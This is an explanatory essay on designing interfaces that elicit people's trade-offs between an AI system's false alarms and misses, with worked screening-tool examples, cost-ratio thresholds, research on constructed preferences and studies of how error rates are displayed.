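# Interfaces for eliciting how people trade off AI errors

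## What people are asked to decide when AI errors trade off

Many AI systems decide which cases call for action. A screening tool picks out the scans that a doctor should examine, and a moderation system picks out the posts to take down. These systems can make two kinds of error. A false alarm, or false positive, is when the system flags or acts on a case that did not call for it. A miss, or false negative, is when it passes over a case that did. Setting a system to flag more cases reduces misses but adds false alarms, so whoever sets it up has to decide how many extra false alarms to accept for each miss avoided.

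Elicitation means asking questions to learn what a person prefers. An interface for eliciting error trade-offs includes the explanation of the two errors, the display of how often each occurs, the questions, any feedback, and the rule that turns the answers into a system setting. In *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, Shi (2026) objects that researchers who train AI systems on human feedback often treat the interface as an implementation detail, although the feedback depends on how the system's behaviour is shown on the screen and what people can do with it.

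### One tool, four settings

Suppose that an AI tool screens 1,000 people for a disease that 50 of them have. The base rate, the share of all cases that really call for action, is then 5%. The tool estimates each person's probability of having the disease and flags everyone above a threshold. The clinic can set that threshold high or low. At one setting, B, the outcome looks like this:

| | Has the disease | Does not have it |
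|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 hits | 60 false alarms |
| Not flagged | 10 misses | 890 correct passes |

This kind of table is called a confusion matrix. Its columns add up to 50 and 950 at every threshold, so the numbers of misses and false alarms determine the rest. At threshold B, the tool misses 20% of the ill and raises a false alarm for 6.3% of the healthy. These two error rates are the tool's operating point at that threshold.

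The clinic can choose among four settings (all the figures are invented):

| Setting | Misses | False alarms | Extra false alarms per miss avoided | Total cost, ratio of 10 | Total cost, ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | – | 220 | 420 |
| B | 10 | 60 | 4 | 160 | 260 |
| C | 4 | 150 | 15 | 190 | 230 |
| D | 1 | 330 | 60 | 340 | 350 |

Moving from A to B avoids 10 misses and adds 40 false alarms, or 4 false alarms per miss avoided. Moving from B to C avoids 6 misses and adds 90 false alarms, or 15 per miss avoided. Moving from C to D avoids 3 misses and adds 180 false alarms, or 60 per miss avoided. The ratio rises because the tool flags the most likely cases first, so each lower threshold adds a group with fewer ill people.

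A person's cost ratio is the number of false alarms that he or she judges as bad as one miss. Someone with a ratio of 10 should accept the move to B, which adds 4 false alarms per miss avoided, and refuse the move to C, which adds 15. If each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 10, B's total is 10 × 10 + 60 = 160, the lowest of any setting. With a ratio of 20, C has the lowest total, 4 × 20 + 150 = 230. Any ratio between 4 and 15 leads to B, and any ratio between 15 and 60 leads to C. An interface for this clinic therefore needs to distinguish a ratio of 12 from one of 18, but not 6 from 12.

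### From the ratio to the threshold

Where the threshold can take any value, the cost ratio determines the best one. Take a single person with probability *p* of having the disease, and let *R* be the cost ratio. Flagging this person is a mistake with probability 1 − *p* and then costs 1, so its expected cost is 1 − *p*. Passing the person over is a mistake with probability *p* and then costs *R*, so its expected cost is *pR*. Flagging is the better course when *pR* is larger than 1 − *p*, that is, when

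*p* > 1 / (1 + *R*).

A ratio of 10 gives a threshold of 1/11, or 0.091, and a ratio of 20 gives 1/21, or 0.048. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows the same result in different terms. If a false alarm has a loss of *c* and a miss has a loss of 1 − *c*, the best threshold is *c*. Since *R* is (1 − *c*)/*c*, the two formulas agree.

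The same rule applies to choosing among the four settings. Moving from A to B flags 50 more people, of whom 10 (20%) are ill. Moving from B to C flags 96 more, of whom 6 (6.3%) are ill, and moving from C to D flags 183 more, of whom 3 (1.6%) are ill. A person with a threshold of 9.1% would want to flag only the first of these groups, while someone with a threshold of 4.8% would also want to flag the second.

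An interface that uses the formula also relies on its assumptions. One is that the tool is calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the cases it rates at 10% turn out positive. If only 3% of the people it rates at 9.1% are in fact ill, then flagging them produces about 32 false alarms for each miss avoided, about three times as many as a person with a ratio of 10 agreed to.

The formula also assumes that the harm from errors adds up, so that the hundredth false alarm is as bad as the first. A clinic with only 100 follow-up appointments breaks this assumption. It can run the tool at B, which flags 100 people, but has no room for the 196 whom C would flag. Flores and colleagues treat decisions under such a quota as a separate kind of problem with its own measures. The formula also treats every miss as equally bad. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a counterexample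 from credit cards, where approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of the payment, which varies.

Finally, correct outcomes are assigned a cost of zero. A hit still involves harm, since the person is ill and needs treatment, so the cost of a miss has to mean the harm that late discovery adds to that of the disease. Likewise, the cost of a false alarm has to mean what a healthy person suffers beyond what they would if correctly cleared. With costs defined this way, the simplification loses nothing, because Elkan shows that the decision depends only on a single number derived from all the costs in a two-by-two table.

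People easily make mistakes when they assign costs to decisions. Elkan's example is a cost table published with a set of German credit data. It puts the cost of lending to a defaulter at 5, that of refusing a good customer at 1, and that of either correct decision at 0. Lending to four good customers leaves the bank 4 better off, while one customer for each of the four combinations of decision and customer type leaves it 4 worse off. The difference is 8, but the table gives 6 because it counts a lost profit of 1 as a cost without counting an earned profit of 1 as a gain. This doesn't change the threshold for lending, since the ratio is 5 either way, but it distorts comparisons of total cost between groups with different shares of good customers.

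### Why the data cannot supply the ratio

Someone has to judge whether avoiding one miss is worth 15 false alarms. A clinic's records can show how many misses and false alarms occur at each threshold, and studies can establish what follows from each error, such as further tests, anxiety or a later and harsher treatment, but neither can determine how to weigh these consequences against each other. Estimates vary widely even when the consequences are largely financial. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) cites two estimates of the ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm in bankruptcy prediction, where a miss leaves an auditor liable to creditors and a false alarm cuts a sound company's access to credit. One estimate is about 35, and the other ranges from 10 to 50. In the screening example, a range of 10 to 50 would leave the choice between B and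 C open.

Philadelphia's probation department had to weigh missed homicides against false alarms. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Forecasting Murder Within a Population of Probationers and Parolees*, a 2017 digest of a study by Berk and colleagues, describes a tool that forecast which people under supervision would be charged with murder or attempted murder within two years. Just over 1% were. Forecasting that nobody would be charged is therefore right almost 99% of the time, but it identifies none of the people the department wanted to supervise more closely. The department decided that a death after a miss was worse than needless supervision after a false alarm, so it accepted more false alarms. With this weighting, the tool correctly classified 43% of the people who were later charged and 93% of the others. That is roughly 4 hits, 6 misses and 70 false alarms per 1,000 people.

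Logistic regression, an older statistical method, found fewer than 1% of the future offenders. The digest attributes the gain to the newer algorithm, but it does not mention giving the older one the same cost ratio, so part of the gain may come from the department's judgement about errors. Determining whether the extra supervision prevented any killings would take a separate evaluation.

Accuracy, the share of cases that the tool gets right, counts every error the same, so anyone who picks a setting by accuracy fixes the ratio at 1. In the screening example, accuracy is 96.0% at A, 93.0% at B, 84.6% at C and 66.9% at D. A tool that flags nobody has an accuracy of 95.0%, so by this measure sending all 50 ill people home is better than running the tool at B. Elkan points out that standard learning algorithms, which are designed to maximize accuracy, in effect use a threshold of 0.5, which is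 what the formula gives for a ratio of 1.

Flores and colleagues object that few real decisions fit this assumption. In screening for prostate cancer, a miss can end in death and a false alarm in treatment that causes erectile dysfunction, and patients differ in how they weigh the two. Yet accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three 2024 research conferences they reviewed, with a share above 50% at both. A language model sorted the 2,610 papers, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain. The main alternative to accuracy, the area under the ROC curve, summarises how well a model ranks cases over all thresholds. Following earlier work by Hand, Flores and colleagues show that with calibrated scores it averages over cost ratios in proportions determined by the model's scores, so it still involves cost ratios that no one chose.

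### Where the choice arises

Medical diagnosis and criminal justice differ in which error is more serious. Koyejo's lecture slides, *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, contrast a missed cancer, which can kill, with a false alarm in predicting reoffending, which can keep a person in prison longer than is justified. In content moderation, a false alarm removes a legitimate post and a miss leaves a harmful one up. For a chatbot, a false alarm is refusing a harmless question and a miss is helping with a dangerous request.

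AI agents, which carry out computer tasks autonomously, must repeatedly decide whether to act or ask first. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before every file change and command. *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this default safe but says it keeps users from starting a large task and walking away. Some developers turned the checks off entirely, risking destructive actions. As a compromise, Anthropic introduced a classifier that reviews each action before it runs. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes the aim as balancing users' wish not to be interrupted against the need to avoid harmful actions. In the terms of the screening example, asking every time eliminates misses but raises a false alarm for every harmless action, while never asking eliminates false alarms but misses every harmful action. Someone had to choose the classifier's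 operating point between these extremes.

### Preferences that people form while answering

Koyejo's slides then cover metric elicitation, a method that infers how much weight a person puts on different errors from the person's comparisons of confusion matrices. Its basic form assumes that the respondent has fixed weights for false alarms and misses before the first question. Psychologists have found good reason to doubt that people have such weights in advance.

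Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews more than two decades of experiments on this point. In one, gamblers at a Las Vegas casino chose between an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips. They chose the two bets about equally often. When they had to name a selling price for each, they priced the riskier bet higher about 88% of the time, and so did 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet. Two economists, Grether and Plott, tried to eliminate the effect with stronger incentives and other controls, but found it again. A later experiment attributed 90% of such reversals to the difference between choosing and pricing, and 10% to circular preferences.

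Another experiment comes closer to error trade-offs. Participants chose between two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life, and 67% chose that one. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Judging by the figures they supplied, only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Slovic explains the difference by saying that people give the more important attribute more weight when they choose than when they match one quantity to another. If misses matter more to most people than false alarms, asking patients to pick B or C, which is a choice, should give a higher cost ratio than asking how many false alarms equal one miss, which is a matching task. This is an inference, because the road safety experiment did not involve AI errors.

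Psychologists call a preference constructed when a person forms it while answering instead of reporting one they already hold. Slovic expects this especially for decisions that are important, complex and unfamiliar, and few people have ever had to set a screening threshold. However, two sets of experiments eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, which suggests that people can reach steadier answers under the right conditions.

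*Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) compares designing preference questions to architecture rather than archaeology, because the interviewer helps to build a set of values instead of uncovering one. It calls for a "building code", a set of guidelines for avoiding known faults in that construction, which should vary with whether the purpose is design or prediction. Setting a threshold looks more like design, since the answer will govern how a tool treats people. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) goes further and treats elicitation itself as an intervention in what people come to prefer. If this is right, any wording influences the result, even if the designer leaves it to chance.

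Some answers reveal more about people's preferences than others. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) places people's ratings of AI outputs on a scale. Non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no opinion and reply because someone asked, are at the bottom. Constructed preferences carry some information, and settled preferences carry the most. These differences can change results. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts aren't necessarily right, since consistent raters may also have different values from the others. But a chatbot that learned when to refuse from such verdicts would refuse different requests depending on which raters were kept.

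### What makes an answer good

A person's answer about error trade-offs is trustworthy to the extent that it is informed, consistent and stable over time, and that the person still endorses it after reflecting on it.

An informed respondent knows how common the disease is and what happens to a person who is flagged. Someone who imagines a second blood test and someone who imagines surgery are judging different consequences. Both may answer consistently, so consistency checks cannot detect the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the same problem with the word "helpful", which one rater reads as informative and another as emotionally supportive.

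Consistency means that equivalent questions lead to compatible answers. A person who prefers B to C has a ratio below 15. If the same person then equates one miss with 20 false alarms, at least one of the two answers is an artifact of how the question was asked. Stability means that a person gives the same answer when asked the same question days or months later. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a classic study by Converse, who asked people the same political questions at different times and found so little agreement between their answers that many seemed to have had no opinion. But people can also change their answers for good reason. A patient who has since experienced a false alarm, for example, may reasonably give a different ratio because of what they learned from it.

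Kanwal and Tran stress endorsement, arguing from theory and earlier findings rather than a test of their own. A person with a ratio of 20 should still stand by it after seeing what it entails, in this case following up 150 healthy people to find 46 of the 50 who are ill. Approval of the method of asking is weaker evidence than endorsement of the ratio. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had people convey their preferences to an AI through both written prompts and choices. As few as two choices predicted what a person wanted as well as the prompt did, but participants misjudged which approach worked better and often picked the less accurate one.

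## Defining the errors, their consequences and the options

People can only judge how many false alarms one miss is worth if they know what each error leads to. Respondents in a trial of metric elicitation asked for fuller descriptions of these consequences. The designer therefore starts by listing the errors and describing what happens after each one, who is affected and whether anyone can undo it. The designer then has to work out which settings the clinic could actually choose.

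### What follows each error

For the screening tool, the descriptions might look like this (the details are invented):

| Error | What happens next | Who bears it | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm, then a phone call | A nurse asks about symptoms and clears the person | The person, who worries for a day, and the nurse, who spends ten minutes | Almost entirely |
| False alarm, then a biopsy | A doctor removes tissue and the result takes two weeks | The person, and patients who wait longer for the same doctor | The worry ends, but a complication may last |
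| Miss, with another screening in a year | The disease goes untreated for up to a year | The ill person and their family | Partly, through later and harsher treatment |
| Miss, with no further screening | The person finds out from symptoms | The ill person and their family | Often not |

Suppose every flag leads straight to a biopsy, and a patient judges one miss to be as bad as 10 needless biopsies. At that ratio of 10, the best setting is B, with 10 misses and 60 false alarms. Now suppose the patient feels the same about the disease and biopsies, but a nurse phones each flagged person instead, and the call always establishes whether the flag was correct. If the patient considers one needless biopsy as bad as eight needless calls, one miss is as bad as 80 false alarms, and the best setting is D, with 1 miss and 330 false alarms.

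In practice, a call would not clear everyone. If a fifth of the healthy people called still have a biopsy, a false alarm is on average as bad as 1/8 + 1/5 = 0.325 of a biopsy. The ratio is then 10/0.325, or about 31, which leads to C. This still assumes that the nurse never turns a hit back into a miss by reassuring someone who is ill. The three procedures lead to different settings, so the question has to describe the procedure the clinic uses.

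People's answers may depend on whether an error can be repaired afterwards, in ways that adding up the harms would not predict. *Do we prefer preventing mistakes or fixing them?* (Young, 2024) reports American research on wrongly given or withheld punishments and rewards, in which people's views about which errors to prevent differed from their views about which to correct. A moderation team that asks about wrongly removed posts should therefore say whether the author can appeal and how long the appeal takes.

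### Experiments on the cost of recovering from errors

The most direct test of how consequences affect the preference between false alarms and misses comes from research on input devices. A gesture recogniser raises a false alarm when it carries out a command the user did not give, and it misses when it ignores one the user did give. *False Positives vs. False Negatives* (Lafreniere, Jonker and colleagues, UIST 2021) reported two experiments in which participants selected tiles on a screen while the software introduced both kinds of error at a fixed rate. The researchers varied how long it took to recover from each kind, and also examined time pressure and multitasking. Participants then said which error they preferred and rated their frustration.

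Longer recovery made people more frustrated and made them dislike whichever error caused it. But participants disliked false alarms more than recovery time alone would explain, by the equivalent of about 1.5 seconds or more of extra recovery time. On that estimate, a false alarm that takes one second to undo is about as bad as a miss that takes two and a half. Participants' explanations included the attention they needed to notice an unwanted action and the effort of switching from the task to the repair. A designer who considered only recovery time would have set this recogniser to produce too many false alarms.

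The 1.5-second figure doesn't apply to biopsies, and even the direction of the bias may not be the same. A user whose gesture fails notices at once and repeats it, whereas a patient whose disease a screening tool misses goes home reassured. The experiment still gives reason to ask about attention and interruption as well as time, and to expect that changing how people recover from errors will change which errors they prefer.

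*XR Input Error Mediation for Hand-Based Input* (2023) supports this with richer scenarios for headsets that recognise bare-hand gestures. The study surveyed 224 people and then had 18 try scenarios in virtual reality. The described consequences changed which error people considered worse and whether they wanted the system to ask, act or hold back when it was unsure. The consequences were still inconveniences, but the study varied what the error meant within a task, which is close to what a consequence description does.

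Errors also affect the people who work with the tool, and different errors can affect them differently. *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?* (2024) had people look for sea creatures in images on which a detector had drawn boxes. The researchers either doubled the number of boxes by adding false ones at random or removed half of the correct ones. Both changes made people less accurate, but only the false boxes slowed them down significantly, to an average of 21.9 seconds per image. In a clinic, the equivalent would be doctors' time, which a patient comparing the two errors might overlook.

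In another task, false alarms did no such harm. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) tested inspectors whom an AI system directed to possible faults in products. They rarely accepted its false alarms, although many earlier studies had found false alarms more damaging than misses. This was probably because the products had to meet a clearly defined standard, so any deviation was a fault and inspectors only had to decide whether there was one, whereas a shadow on a scan is harder to dismiss. The harm from a false alarm therefore depends partly on how easily someone can check it, and a designer can't safely assume it will be the same in a different task.

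The way a designer presents an error's consequences can also affect people's answers. *Investigating Cross-Modal Approaches for Evaluating Error Acceptability of a Recognition-Based Input Technique* compared text descriptions, videos and interactive simulations of gesture errors. Video conveyed how the errors unfolded, while interaction gave people a better sense of the effort and frustration. A clinic can give respondents a practice call from the nurse, but it cannot let them experience a late diagnosis. Presenting one error vividly and the other in a line of text could bias the answers, so both descriptions should use the same medium and similar detail.

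Letting people experience the consequences of errors in a game, then inferring the ratio from what they do, would confuse a reluctance to adapt with a judgement about which error is worse. People differ greatly in how far they adjust their caution, and some barely adjust it even when they would clearly gain by doing so. Decidables' *Bias and Incentive*, an interactive teaching page, does something similar to such a game. Readers decide whether a signal is present, first with large penalties for misses and then with large penalties for false alarms, and the page estimates how far their threshold moved.

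### When two kinds of error are too few

A single cost ratio assumes that all misses are equally bad and all false alarms are equally bad. Suppose the tool misses 10 people at setting B, 2 with an aggressive form of the disease and 8 with a slow form. A patient judges missing an aggressive case to be as bad as 40 false alarms and missing a slow one to be as bad as 5. The average miss at B is then as bad as 12 false alarms. Moving to C would avoid 6 misses but add 90 false alarms, or 15 per miss avoided, so a ratio of 12 favours staying at B.

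Whether this is right depends on which misses the move from B to C avoids. C adds 90 false alarms. If it finds 6 slow cases, it avoids harm equal to 30 false alarms, and the patient should stay at B. If it finds both aggressive cases and 4 slow ones, it avoids harm equal to 100 false alarms, and the patient should move to C. The average hides this difference, so here the interface needs to ask about the two forms of the disease separately. An average would be enough if every setting missed the two forms in the same proportion.

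Settings can also differ in which groups their errors affect. If two settings each produce 60 false alarms, one may spread them evenly across age groups while the other puts 50 of them on people over 70, for whom a biopsy is riskier. Someone can object to the second setting because false alarms harm older people more or because the burden is unequal. Separate weights for each group capture the greater harm, but the objection to inequality depends on the gap between groups, so the interface has to ask about it separately.

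The order of errors can matter as well. In *Effect of Motion-Gesture Recognizer Error Pattern on User Workload and Behavior*, Katsuragawa, Kamal and Lank studied a recogniser that applies a strict threshold to a first attempt, then a looser one to a second attempt if the first nearly succeeded. They simulated it with a hidden human operator to hold the overall recognition rates constant. Users reported a lower workload when the pattern of errors spared them repeated failures. One ignored gesture is a small burden, but several in a row are worse than the same number spread out, and a designer who treated every miss as equal would overlook this difference.

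An AI agent that can act, ask or hold back needs more than two error types. Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to each question to the user, 5 to failing to do something the user wanted, and 50 to doing something the user had not authorised. Let *p* be the probability that the user would approve the action. The expected loss is then 50(1 − *p*) for acting, 5*p* for holding back and 1 for asking. The agent should act when *p* is above 98%, hold back when it is below 20%, and ask in between.

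If the unauthorised action is easy to reverse, such as drafting an email that nobody sends, its harm might be rated 2 instead of 50. The agent should then act whenever *p* is above 50%. An interface that groups the draft with deleting a database under "exceeding its authority" would get one answer for two cases that need very different settings. Asking may also do more harm as questions accumulate, since users may turn the checks off, as some users of Claude Code did.

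Each added error type requires more questions, because it adds one more ratio to learn. Suppose a ratio could lie anywhere from 1 to 100 and each answer halves the remaining range on a logarithmic scale. After four consistent answers, the top of the range is only about a third higher than the bottom. Two error types have one ratio between them, so they need four questions. A clinic that counts aggressive misses, slow misses and false alarms separately for each of two age groups has six error types and five ratios, so it needs 20 questions. People who answer inconsistently need more.

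Each added type also needs its own data. Meta's *False Positive Volume* describes how the company estimates the number of wrongful enforcement actions on Facebook. Meta measures precision, the share of actions that were correct, separately for each type of harm, since the figure for spam would be misleading for violence and incitement. When a category has too few samples, Meta uses the precision of the next broader category. Doing the same in an elicitation interface would be risky. If a clinic had records of only a few aggressive cases and used the overall miss rate for them, respondents would seem to be weighing missed aggressive cases when the numbers came mostly from slow ones.

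A designer can keep the list of errors short by splitting an error type only when the two kinds have consequences different enough to change the choice and their proportions vary across the available settings. If people object to how errors are distributed across groups, the clinic should report errors for each group separately, even if it doesn't ask for a separate trade-off ratio for each.

### Offering only what the tool can deliver

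Running the tool on cases with known outcomes and counting its errors at each threshold shows which settings are achievable. *Detecting Relevance during Decision-Making from Eye Movements for UI Adaptation* (2020) did this for a system that infers from eye movements which items on a screen matter to a person. The system's recogniser counts votes, and requiring more votes before it treats an item as relevant reduces both false alarms and hits. The paper traced this trade-off in a stock-trading task and a room-search task. According to the paper, designers should care more about avoiding false alarms if the interface highlights relevant items, and more about finding everything relevant if it hides irrelevant ones.

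If the clinic lets people state any combination they like, it may be unable to interpret their answers, although giving them that freedom may seem more respectful. Suppose a patient asks for 2 misses and 30 false alarms. No setting delivers this, so the clinic has to find the closest one. B has 8 more misses and 30 more false alarms than the patient wanted, while C has 2 more misses and 120 more false alarms. B is closer for someone with a ratio below 15, and C is closer for someone with a ratio above 15. The clinic therefore needs the patient's ratio to interpret the answer, but the question was supposed to reveal that ratio.

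Other invented combinations waste questions. If a patient prefers 10 misses and 60 false alarms to 12 misses and 80 false alarms, the clinic learns only that the patient dislikes both errors. A hypothetical pair can be useful if it requires accepting more of one error to get fewer of the other, because it may narrow the estimate of the ratio faster than the available settings do. The interface should then tell people that the pair is hypothetical, since someone who thinks it is available may resist any setting that is worse.

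The clinic can produce some combinations of errors between those of two settings by assigning people to the settings at random. If it ran the tool at B for half the people and at C for the other half, it would expect 7 misses and 105 false alarms per 1,000 people. But two people with the same score could then receive different treatment by chance. A respondent who accepts the averages may still object to this, so the interface should offer the combination only with an explanation of how the clinic would produce it.

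What happens to flagged people also determines which settings are feasible. If they go straight to a biopsy and the clinic has room for only 100, asking people to choose between B and C raises hopes the clinic can't meet. If a nurse can phone 400 people instead, all four settings are possible, because even D flags only 379. With four settings and one ratio, two questions are enough for a consistent respondent. They first choose between B and C, then between A and B if they chose B, or between C and D if they chose C.

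Even real settings have uncertain error rates. If the clinic's test data contained only 50 ill people and the tool missed 4 of them at setting C, the observed miss rate is 8%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 19%, so C might miss 1 ill person in 50 or more than 9. The clinic should collect more data to narrow this range before it asks anyone to weigh small differences between settings.

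### Open questions before trade-offs

The designer's list of errors and consequences may leave out what matters most to the people affected. A patient may care mainly about losing a day's wages, or about having to tell a child. When patients are asked how many false alarms equal one miss, they can express such concerns only through the number they give. Interviews before the trade-off questions can bring these concerns out. An interviewer might ask what happened the last time the clinic called the person back, and what would make a missed diagnosis worse.

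Interviews are slow, and researchers have begun to test language models as interviewers. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called generative active task elicitation. A language model asks a person questions, choosing each one based on the earlier answers. A model then uses the transcript to predict the person's decisions in new cases. The researchers tried three kinds of question: examples for the person to judge, yes-or-no questions, and open-ended questions.

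The researchers recruited 388 people for three tasks, which were to learn which online articles a person would like to read, when the person thought it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses the person would accept as valid. Each person interacted with one method for five minutes and then judged a set of test cases. The researchers measured how much probability the model, GPT-4, gave to the answers the person chose. They compared questioning by the model with no questioning and with short instructions that people wrote themselves. For articles, they also compared it with having people label examples chosen either at random or to cover varied topics.

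Model-led questioning predicted people's judgements better than their own written instructions in 6 of 10 comparisons, and in 7 of 10 when the measure also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better in every task, although the moral reasoning task had too few participants to establish the difference. People generally found the dialogue no more demanding than writing instructions, and they said it raised considerations they had not anticipated.

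People's written instructions can differ from the choices they make on specific cases. In the email task, one participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". On average, predictions from the written instructions were slightly worse than those made without any information about the person, though the difference may be noise. A patient who writes "never miss a cancer" may likewise accept some misses after seeing how many biopsies it takes to avoid the last one.

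Li and colleagues also tested whether talking to the model had changed people's views. They compared the share of people who answered yes to each test question after a dialogue with the share after writing instructions, and found no effect. This result is reassuring, but the test was weak. With 20 to 30 people for each method in each task, a shift of 20 percentage points on a single question could easily be mistaken for chance. Shifts in opposite directions would also cancel out.

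The tasks did not involve false alarms and misses, and none had serious consequences for the participants. The researchers warn that interaction may lead people to give too much weight to a model's predictions. When they replaced the participants with simulated people, the simulations imitated real answers poorly in the moral reasoning task. A clinic therefore has little reason to substitute a model's answers for its patients' own, even if it uses a model to interview them.

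In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) moved the questions from a separate dialogue into the interface. Their system, Ditto, generates a working interface from a request and marks places where it made a choice the user had not specified. A mark may contain a question, alternatives or a slot for the user to fill.

In a preparatory study, researchers showed ten people finished interfaces generated by an AI tool and asked what they would change. The participants made 332 requests. Several said that the polished appearance had kept them from thinking of changes, and one said that plain boxes would have felt easier to change. The same could happen with a neat table of errors and consequences. A designer who wants patients to add to the table should probably show it as a rough draft with empty rows.

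Twelve people then used Ditto for learning, writing and planning tasks. Over 36 sessions they saw 330 marks and acted on 139 (42%). They rated 169 preferences and said that 63% of these had emerged when they saw the mark, rather than already being on their minds. This fits the view that people construct many preferences while answering. It also means that a trade-off question based only on what people volunteer would leave out much of what they care about once someone raises it.

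When people used a mark to express a preference, they picked one of the displayed alternatives 79% of the time. The system may have offered good alternatives, or people may have taken whatever was in front of them. It is unclear which happened, because the study had no comparison group that used an interface without marks. The choices also showed little sign of reflecting lasting preferences about layout, but the tasks varied so much that only six pairs of choices were comparable. A further study over several days included only three of the participants, too few to settle the question.

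In a dialogue about screening, a model's suggestions could directly change the patient's cost ratio. The question "Would complications from an unnecessary biopsy worry you?" may lead a patient who had never considered complications to count them, which lowers the ratio. A question about a cancer that spreads during a year's delay may raise it. Either question can give the patient information they needed. But the model might mention only one of these harms, or dwell on one, and nobody might notice because the patient's answers would sound like their own.

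A clinic can limit this by asking an open question first and recording the answer before the model suggests anything. The model can then go through the same list of consequences for both errors with every patient, choosing at random which error to present first. The record should show which considerations the patient raised and which the model supplied. It should also keep the suggestions that the patient declined, because a patient's decision that biopsy complications don't matter, for example, is also information about their preferences. Kim and colleagues found that people rated marks they had ignored almost as useful as those they had acted on (3.92 against 4.02 out of 5). Some participants said that an unused alternative had confirmed that they preferred what was already there.

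## Showing error rates so that people understand them

The clinic now has four achievable settings and a description of what follows each error. It still has to show people how often the errors happen, and even correct figures can mislead them. To compare two settings, a person has to know which group each percentage refers to and how many people are in that group. They also have to know whether the display starts with people's health and then shows the tool's verdicts, or the reverse.

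### Two correct percentages for each error

At setting C, the tool flags 196 of 1,000 people, of whom 46 are ill, and clears 804, of whom 4 are ill. The clinic can express each error as a share of the people in one state of health or as a share of the people who got one result:

| | Count | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Misses among the ill | 4 of 50 | 8% |
| Misses among the people cleared | 4 of 804 | 0.5% |
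| False alarms among the healthy | 150 of 950 | 15.8% |
| False alarms among the people flagged | 150 of 196 | 76.5% |

A patient who reads that 0.5% of the people a tool clears are ill and 77% of its flags are false will picture a tool that almost never misses an illness and mostly raises false alarms. A patient who reads that the same tool misses 8% of ill people and raises a false alarm for 16% of healthy people will think the two errors are about equally common. The false alarm percentage is about 150 times the miss percentage in the first description and about twice the miss percentage in the second, while the tool actually produces 37.5 false alarms per miss. People need the counts of both errors to apply a judgment about how many times worse one miss is than one false alarm.

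The statement that makes setting C sound best is that 99.5% of the people it clears are healthy. That share is high at every setting because 95% of everyone screened is healthy to begin with. It is 97.9% at A, 98.9% at B, 99.5% at C and 99.8% at D, so someone who compared settings this way would hardly notice that A misses 20 people and D misses 1.

Percentages like these can change how people judge an error. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants acted as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When an AI tool had also missed the bleed, half sided with the patient. Only a third did so when they also learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of cleared scans that do contain a bleed. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's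 at fault?* gives the rate as 1%. The experiment had two groups, of 652 and 682 people, and one group judged a missed cancer instead of a bleed.

These jurors could not judge from the 1% figure how good the AI was at finding bleeds. If 1% of all scans contained a bleed, an AI that cleared every scan would also have a false omission rate of 1%, and its agreement with the radiologist would provide no evidence about whether a scan contained a bleed. Its miss rate, the share of bleeds it overlooks, would be 100%.

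Telling participants that half of the AI's flags were false also made them more sympathetic to a radiologist who wrongly overruled it. Bernstein, who wrote the study, suggests in an interview with AJMC (2026) that people otherwise tend to overestimate AI's accuracy. So leaving out the error rates can also sway their judgment.

One weakness of counts is that they depend on the base rate. Suppose the clinic measured its error rates on a group in which 5% were ill, but only 1% of the people it will screen are ill. If the error rates stay the same, moving from B to C then avoids 1.2 misses per 1,000 people and adds about 94 false alarms. That is 78 false alarms per miss avoided instead of 15, so someone with a ratio of 20 should now refuse the move. The display should therefore show counts for the people who will be screened, even if the clinic measured the error rates on a different group.

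### Labels and reading direction

*Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding* (Shen, Jin et al., 2020) tested whether ordinary people can read a confusion matrix. Its example was COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A false alarm here is a defendant whom COMPAS labels high risk but who does not reoffend.

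The researchers first interviewed seven people from non-technical university courses and surveyed 102 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The matrix used the standard terms "true positive", "false positive", "true negative" and "false negative". All seven interviewees and 98% of those surveyed had trouble with them. One interviewee associated "positive" with a worrying result from a doctor, but couldn't tell whether here it meant "high risk" or "reoffended".

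The layout also caused trouble. Among survey respondents, 54% were unsure which way to read the table, for example whether it started from people's risk label or from what they later did. The survey also found that 45% confused the table's layers, for example by taking everyone labelled positive for the true positives. About 10% wanted help comparing quantities. The researchers warn that the unfamiliar terms may have made the other problems look worse.

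They then designed four alternatives, each to address one of these problems. One kept the matrix but replaced the terms with plain descriptions, such as "labelled high risk" and "reoffended". The other three used the same plain labels in a flow chart with arrows, a tree diagram and a bar chart. In the main experiment, 574 people on Mechanical Turk completed the task, and the researchers kept 483 after removing those who had failed an attention check, given nonsense answers or seen a confusion matrix before. Each person saw one of the five displays, with figures for two groups of defendants.

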